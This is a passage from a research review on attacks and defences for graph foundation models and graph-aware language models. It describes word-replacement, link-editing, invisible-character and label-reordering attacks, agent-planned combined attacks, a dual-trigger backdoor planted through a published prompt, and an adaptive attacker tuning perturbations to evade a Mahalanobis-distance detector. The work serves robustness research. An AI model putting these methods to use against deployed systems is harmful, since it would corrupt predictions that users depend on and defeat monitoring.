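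Smoothing, the noise-based method behind GraphPAR's certificate, lowered GraphAny's loss from 38% to 19%, but the loss rose to 31% when the attacker averaged the gradient over 32 samples of noise. On GFT, smoothing raised the loss from 49% to 68% even without an adaptive attacker, because the noise pushed vectors to the wrong codebook entries. The certificate was too small to help. With the same amount of noise, the median guarantee on GFT covered changes of length 0.58, while the attack used changes of length 4.

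Margin hardening retrains GFT's encoder and codebook so that vectors sit further from the points where they would be assigned a different codebook entry. The average margin rose from 0.52 to 0.77, but the loss under attack also rose, from 46% to 59%. Kumar and Mishra suggest that spreading the entries apart makes wrong assignments rarer but each one more damaging.

GCN-SVD cleans a graph by keeping only the main patterns in its links. OpenGraph already does this to build its tokens, so any pattern the attacker alters passes through the filter. On Citeseer, GCN-SVD lowered OpenGraph's clean accuracy from 61% to 42%. On PubMed, it raised the loss under attack from 17% to 36%.

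A fifth idea, reducing how much GFT's decoder relies on the codebook, cut the loss from 49% to 32% under the original attack. An adaptive attacker shifted to the decoder's other input and caused a 77% loss with or without the change.

Zhang and colleagues had similar results with two older defences that remove or discount links between dissimilar nodes. Neither helped consistently on Cora and Citeseer, possibly because how dissimilar two nodes must be for their link to be suspicious differs from graph to graph.

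### Detecting an attack

A defender may be able to notice an attack without undoing it. Kumar and Mishra measure how unusual a vector s is by its Mahalanobis distance from the clean vectors:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average clean vector and C describes how much clean vectors vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a shift of 5 is normal in the first direction but very suspicious in the second. The detector needs only clean examples.

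The main score is AUC, which the AGP tests also used. On the scale used here, 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Caught" is the share of attacked vectors that the detector flags when it also flags 5% of clean ones. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the clean vectors vary substantially.

| Model | Effective dimension | AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | 5 | 1.00 | 100% |
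| GFT | 3 | 1.00 | 100% |
| ZeroG | 73 | 0.66 | 8% |

When clean vectors vary in only a few directions, an attack is likely to push them in a direction in which they don't normally vary. ZeroG's embeddings vary in many directions, which makes an attack harder to detect. Detection was also weak on OpenGraph and AnyGraph, where the best AUCs were 0.72 and 0.67, respectively, even when the attack had broken the model.

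An adaptive attacker can add a penalty for looking unusual to avoid detection. On GraphAny, this lowered the detector's AUC to 0.54 but also reduced the loss from the attack from 37% to 12%. On GFT, however, one setting of the penalty raised the loss from 48% to 58% while lowering the AUC to 0.87. If the clean and attacked scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would catch only about half of the attacked vectors at a 5% false alarm rate.

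With a false alarm rate of about 5%, if 100 out of 100,000 inputs were attacked, a detector that caught all 100 would also raise about 5,000 false alarms. The detector is better suited to attacks that change many nodes at once, because a jump in the alarm rate from 5% to 50% across a graph would be obvious. A fraudster who alters a single account wouldn't cause such a jump.

These tests also provide little evidence about real inputs. The GFT attack has no version that works by changing the input, and the GraphAny attack used in the defence tests changes the internal distances between its linear models' predictions, not the node features. The feature attack that removed up to 98% of GraphAny's accuracy may leave different traces. A developer would need to test such a monitor on edited graphs and texts before relying on it.

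## Attacks through text, structure and prompts on graph models that use language models

Anyone can edit the text of their own profile, even though outsiders can't change the vectors inside a company's model. Control over text matters more when a graph model passes its input to a language model, which processes the text in detail and answers in words. Attacks through text and links have reduced the accuracy of several such models by a third or more, and so has adding irrelevant answers to the question. However, most of these results come from language models released in 2023. Newer ones seem much less affected by false links and more affected by altered text.

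### How a node becomes a question

Suppose a model has to sort a Cora paper into one of seven research topics. The language model receives the paper's text, some vectors that represent its neighbours, and an instruction to choose from a list of topics. Language models turn every piece of text (a token) into a vector before processing it. A small trained network, the projector, can therefore convert graph vectors into the same format and put them in the same row:

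$$Z_i = (h_{j_1}, \dots, h_{j_k},\ x_i^1, \dots, x_i^m)$$

Here the h's are vectors for k neighbours of node i, and the x's are token vectors for the text and the question. The language model writes its answer Y one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it:

$$p(Y \mid Z_i) = \prod_{r} p(y_r \mid Z_i,\ y_1, \dots, y_{r-1})$$

Training on graphs usually leaves the language model frozen and updates only the projector and any graph encoder in front of it. *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of this kind.

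| Model | How it represents the neighbourhood | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | A fixed-length list of text vectors | Vicuna-7B (2023) |
| GraphPrompter | A graph attention network | Llama-2-7B (2023) |
| GraphTranslator | GraphSAGE | ChatGLM-6B (2023) |

An attacker can alter the links between nodes, as with any graph network. They can also reword a node's text or replace its characters with others that look the same. If they have access to the question given to the model, they can rearrange the list of possible answers.

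### Replacing words and editing links

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues used three citation graphs (Cora, PubMed and OGB-arXiv) and three Amazon product graphs (OGB-Products, Computers and Sports). They ran the text and edge attacks on the citation graphs and OGB-Products.

The text attacks, HLBB and TextHoaxer, replace a few words with near-synonyms. Both have access only to the model's predicted label. They search for a version of the text that changes the label, then bring its meaning as close as possible to the original. The edge attacks, Nettack and PR-BCD, used a separate GCN to choose their edits. The table gives the relative accuracy loss, in per cent, under the most damaging attack of each type.

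| Model | What the attacker changes | Cora | PubMed | OGB-Products | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | Words | 46.8 | 29.4 | 37.4 | 27.3 |
| LLaGA | Edges | 43.1 | 36.5 | 58.7 | 37.5 |
| GraphPrompter | Words | 38.7 | 23.5 | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| GraphPrompter | Edges | 10.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| GraphTranslator | Words | 24.2 | 21.0 | 15.2 | 8.5 |
| GraphTranslator | Edges | 22.6 | 9.7 | 24.2 | None |

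GraphPrompter resists edge attacks well, probably because it gives the language model the node's own text separately, and that text stays intact when only the links change. LLaGA is vulnerable to both edge and text attacks. The paper attributes LLaGA's large losses under text attacks to its reliance on text. It later contradicts this by citing LLaGA as a model that resists text attacks, but the figures support the earlier account.

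GraphTranslator's smaller losses are weak evidence of robustness. Its clean accuracy was only 24.5% on Cora and 15.4% on OGB-arXiv, and rewording a text is unlikely to change the predictions of a model that makes little use of it. The samples were also small, because each run attacked only a tenth of the test nodes that the model had classified correctly. If Cora's test set was the usual fifth of the graph, each run on Cora attacked about 48 papers for LLaGA and 13 for GraphTranslator.

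Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, explain that LLaGA's list is fragile because it has a fixed number of places for each node's neighbours, such as ten, and LLaGA fills any spare ones with placeholders. The average Cora paper has four links, so an attacker can fill the other six places by adding links to unrelated papers, which then outnumber the real neighbours. When the researchers filled the places with several heavily linked papers, LLaGA's accuracy on Cora fell from 89% to 30%. On PubMed, a larger graph, it fell only from 90% to 76%.

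The same study tested text changes that a person can't see. One attack swaps letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. Another inserts control characters, so that the text looks normal on screen but the computer stores its characters in a different order. The researchers looked for changes that spoiled an English-to-French translation, expecting that text which translates badly would also produce a bad vector. They did not tune the changes against the graph models. Reordering up to a tenth of the average text length cut LLaGA's accuracy on Citeseer from 71% to 20%, and GraphPrompter's from 70% to 27%. A filter that removes control characters and standardises letters might stop much of this, and would be easy to try.

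### Why the order of the answers matters

A language model reads the candidate labels as part of its input text, unlike an ordinary classifier, which has one output for each class. Moving "Theory" from last place to first therefore changes the input and can change the probability of every answer. Training can make this worse if every example lists the topics in the same order. The projector may then learn to signal a topic's position ("the second item") instead of the topic itself ("neural networks"). Position identifies the topic equally well during training, but can lead to wrong answers once someone reorders the list.

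Zhang, Sheng and colleagues shuffled the labels and measured the accuracy of LLaGA and GraphPrompter. They then retrained both models with the labels in a new random order for each example. The figures below are accuracy in per cent.

| Model and graph | Original order | Shuffled | Original order, retrained | Shuffled, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphPrompter, Cora | 67.7 | 53.1 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
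| GraphPrompter, PubMed | 94.4 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| GraphPrompter, OGB-Products | 80.0 | 63.7 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| GraphPrompter, Computers | 78.3 | 57.8 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| GraphPrompter, Sports | 92.0 | 78.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| LLaGA, Cora | 87.8 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 89.5 |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 89.0 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 89.2 |
| LLaGA, OGB-Products | 73.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 72.2 |
| LLaGA, OGB-arXiv | 73.2 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
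| LLaGA, Computers | 87.4 | 81.9 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| LLaGA, Sports | 91.3 | 83.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 |

GraphPrompter lost between 14% and 27% of its accuracy on every graph except PubMed, which has only three labels. LLaGA never lost more than 9%. Retraining with the language model frozen removed nearly all of the sensitivity, which suggests that the parts trained on graphs had learned the fixed order. The problem therefore seems to lie at least as much in how developers connect the graph to the language model as in the language model itself.

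The shuffle was random, so it doesn't show the worst case. Seven labels have 5,040 possible orders, and an attacker could search for a bad one.

TrustGLM also doubled the list of labels by adding irrelevant ones. When labels from citation graphs came before the real ones, GraphPrompter's accuracy on the Computers dataset fell from 78.3% to 20.9%. When the same number of extra labels came after the real ones, it fell only to 69.3%. Most of the larger drop was therefore due to the position of the extra labels rather than their number.

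Like the edits to class descriptions in OFA and ZeroG, these attacks need access that usually only the deployer has. They are more worrying as a sign of unreliability, since a developer could cause the same losses by accident when tidying up a prompt. Retraining also reduced GraphPrompter's accuracy with the original label order by 6.0 points on Sports, 4.1 on Computers and 2.7 on OGB-Products, and LLaGA's by 0.3 points at most. A deployer who controls the prompt could avoid this drop by keeping the labels in the order used in training instead of retraining.

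### Defences against altered text and links

To defend against word replacement, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues ran TextHoaxer on the training texts and added the successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels. On Cora, LLaGA's accuracy under attack rose from 46.7% to 67.9%, and GraphPrompter's from 41.5% to 49.8%. LLaGA recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost to the attack, and GraphPrompter about a third. The researchers do not report the retrained models' accuracy on clean text, so it is unknown whether the defence reduces it. They also used the same attack for training and testing, and an attack that chooses words differently might do more damage.

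Adversarial training gave little protection against edge attacks. The researchers shifted the vectors entering LLaGA's projector or GraphPrompter's graph encoder in the direction that raised the error, either in a single step (FGSM) or in ten smaller ones (PGD).

| Model on Cora | Clean, before | Clean, FGSM | Clean, PGD | Nettack, before | Nettack, FGSM | Nettack, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
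| LLaGA | 87.8 | 88.8 | 88.2 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
| GraphPrompter | 67.7 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 66.1 |

LLaGA became easier to attack. GraphPrompter improved under attack, but its clean accuracy also rose, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. Clean accuracy did not fall on Cora, but both models got significantly worse on OGB-Products. The poor results may come from a mismatch between training and attack, because the nudges used in training changed each number by no more than 0.01, whereas a false link in LLaGA's list replaces a whole vector.

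Olatunji and colleagues propose a defence called GaLGuard, in which GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model, repairs suspicious text before a filter removes links between dissimilar nodes. GaLGuard raised LLaGA's accuracy on Cora under Metattack from 44% to 62%. But Metattack changed only the links in this test, so the result is little evidence of how well GPT-4 Turbo repairs text.

### Newer language models

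The ZeroGAR benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, from September 2026, gives the clearest comparison between generations of language models. Three general-purpose language models received each node's text and neighbourhood as plain words, without a projector or any training on graphs. The attacks were the same as for OFA and ZeroG, and another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, rewrote the texts. The table gives the relative accuracy loss, in per cent, averaged over six graphs and three attack strengths.

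| Language model | Edges changed | Nodes added | Texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (2023) | 13.1 | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (2024) | Gain of 1.3 | Gain of 3.7 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | Gain of 1.6 | 0.3 | 22.9 |

False links hardly affected the two newer models on average, because the node's own text was still correct and a model that interprets text well relies less on the node's neighbours. Rewriting text did more damage than the results suggest at first. The attacker rewrote an average of 23% of the test nodes' texts, so a loss of 23% means the model got about as many predictions wrong as if it had failed on every rewritten node. By the same estimate, Vicuna-7B still classified about three in ten of the rewritten nodes that it would otherwise have got right.

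Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which stronger language models resist structural attacks better but are more sensitive to misleading text. The sensitivity to text may be less worrying than this suggests, because the rewriting prompt asked for fluent text of similar length that would change the predicted class, but did not require the meaning to stay the same. If the new text describes a different topic, an accurate model should change its prediction. TrustGLM's attacks kept closer to the original meaning, so testing newer models with similar edits would be more informative.

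In an earlier comparison, Olatunji and colleagues replaced Vicuna-7B with Llama2-7B in LLaGA, and LLaGA's clean accuracy and vulnerability stayed about the same. The two language models are from the same year and similar in ability, so this result doesn't conflict with ZeroGAR's.

Attacks that change text and links together do the most damage. *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of language-model agents to write a short plan for each target, stating what part of its topic to keep and what misleading content to add. The agents then produce new text and links that fit the plan, test them on an ordinary graph network and revise them, without ever querying the victim model. On Cora and PubMed, averaged over three victims, changing only the text flipped 25.1% of correct predictions, changing only up to two links flipped 11.7%, and doing both flipped 49.8%, which is more than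 the sum of the two. The combined attack is probably stronger because a model can compensate for altered text or links when the other is still correct.

This result is from October 2026, but at least two of the three attacked models, LLaGA and TEA-GLM, normally run on Vicuna-7B. It also assumes that the attacker can rewrite the target's text, as someone could with their own profile. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) argues that attackers often can't modify existing nodes or edges. When Li and colleagues allowed only one new node with two links, the attack flipped at most 12.7% of correct predictions.

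BadGraph, from *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, also changes text and links together. It cut the accuracy of a DeepSeek model on Cora by 76.3%, so using a newer language model doesn't by itself protect against a combined attack. The amount of editing also matters. When Li and colleagues allowed at most two changed links per target, BadGraph flipped only 19% to 22% of correct predictions on Cora, though they tested it on different victim models. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) found that poisoning attacks usually became stronger when text changes were added to edge changes. These studies all measure accuracy, and none reports gaps between demographic groups.

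### A backdoor with two triggers

*Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, from October 2025, attacks graph foundation models in which the language model only turns text into vectors. Its main victim, GraphCLIP, compares a node's surroundings with a sentence that describes each class:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\ \text{sim}\big(g(A,\ X + p),\ f(t_y)\big)$$

Here X holds the text vectors of the node and its surroundings, A holds the links, p is the prompt, g is the frozen graph encoder, f is the frozen language encoder and $t_y$ is the sentence for class y. The attacker trains and publishes p, as in TGPA, but can't change either encoder. They know the prompting method, the labelled examples and the texts of the nodes that the user will classify. At prediction time, they can rewrite the text of a victim node and attach other nodes to it.

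Attackers can't set the attached nodes' features directly, because the model computes these from text. Older graph triggers depend on setting them directly. One of them, UGBA, had a success rate of 66.2% on Cora with five labelled examples per class, but it lowered clean accuracy from 70.7% to 38.3%, which a user would notice.

The new attack therefore adds a text trigger. A language model such as DeepSeek-V3 makes small changes to the victim's text that push it towards the target class. The prompt then has less to learn, which helps because it has few trainable parameters. A trained network then attaches up to three nodes and picks their texts from real nodes in the graph so that they look natural. Together, the two triggers succeeded on 94.4% of nodes in Cora and 93.9% in CiteSeer, and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. With a single attached node, the success rates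 were 84.4% and 79.1%.

Although the attacked models use language models, this backdoor works mainly through the graph, and the text trigger contributed little. With DeepSeek-V3, the text trigger raised the success rate by 1.7 points on Cora and 3.4 on CiteSeer compared with the structural trigger alone, and two versions that changed individual words lowered it on Cora. Most of the improvement over UGBA must therefore come from how the attack selects and connects the extra nodes. On another foundation model, G2P2, UGBA had a success rate of at least 95% on all three graphs without any text trigger.

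A malicious prompt trained on Cora also worked on a different dataset, CiteSeer, where the attack succeeded on 89.0% of nodes. Clean accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with a benign prompt.

The paper tested two defences: pruning links between dissimilar nodes, and fine-tuning the prompt on ten clean examples per class. A hardened version of the attack adds random noise to the prompt during training and randomly removes some nodes and links. The table gives success rates in per cent, using the noise level at which the hardened version best withstood fine-tuning.

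| Graph and version | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, basic | 92.9 | 94.5 | 55.7 |
| Cora, hardened | 98.6 | 99.0 | 72.8 |
| CiteSeer, basic | 95.3 | 91.5 | 49.9 |
| CiteSeer, hardened | 99.7 | 93.7 | 89.5 |

Pruning failed on both graphs, and on Cora it also lowered clean accuracy by eight points for the basic version. Fine-tuning helped more, but even with the basic version, about half of the triggered nodes still received the attacker's label. On Cora, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy to about 74%, compared with 70.8% for a benign prompt trained on five examples per class, so a user who checked only accuracy would think the prompt had improved.
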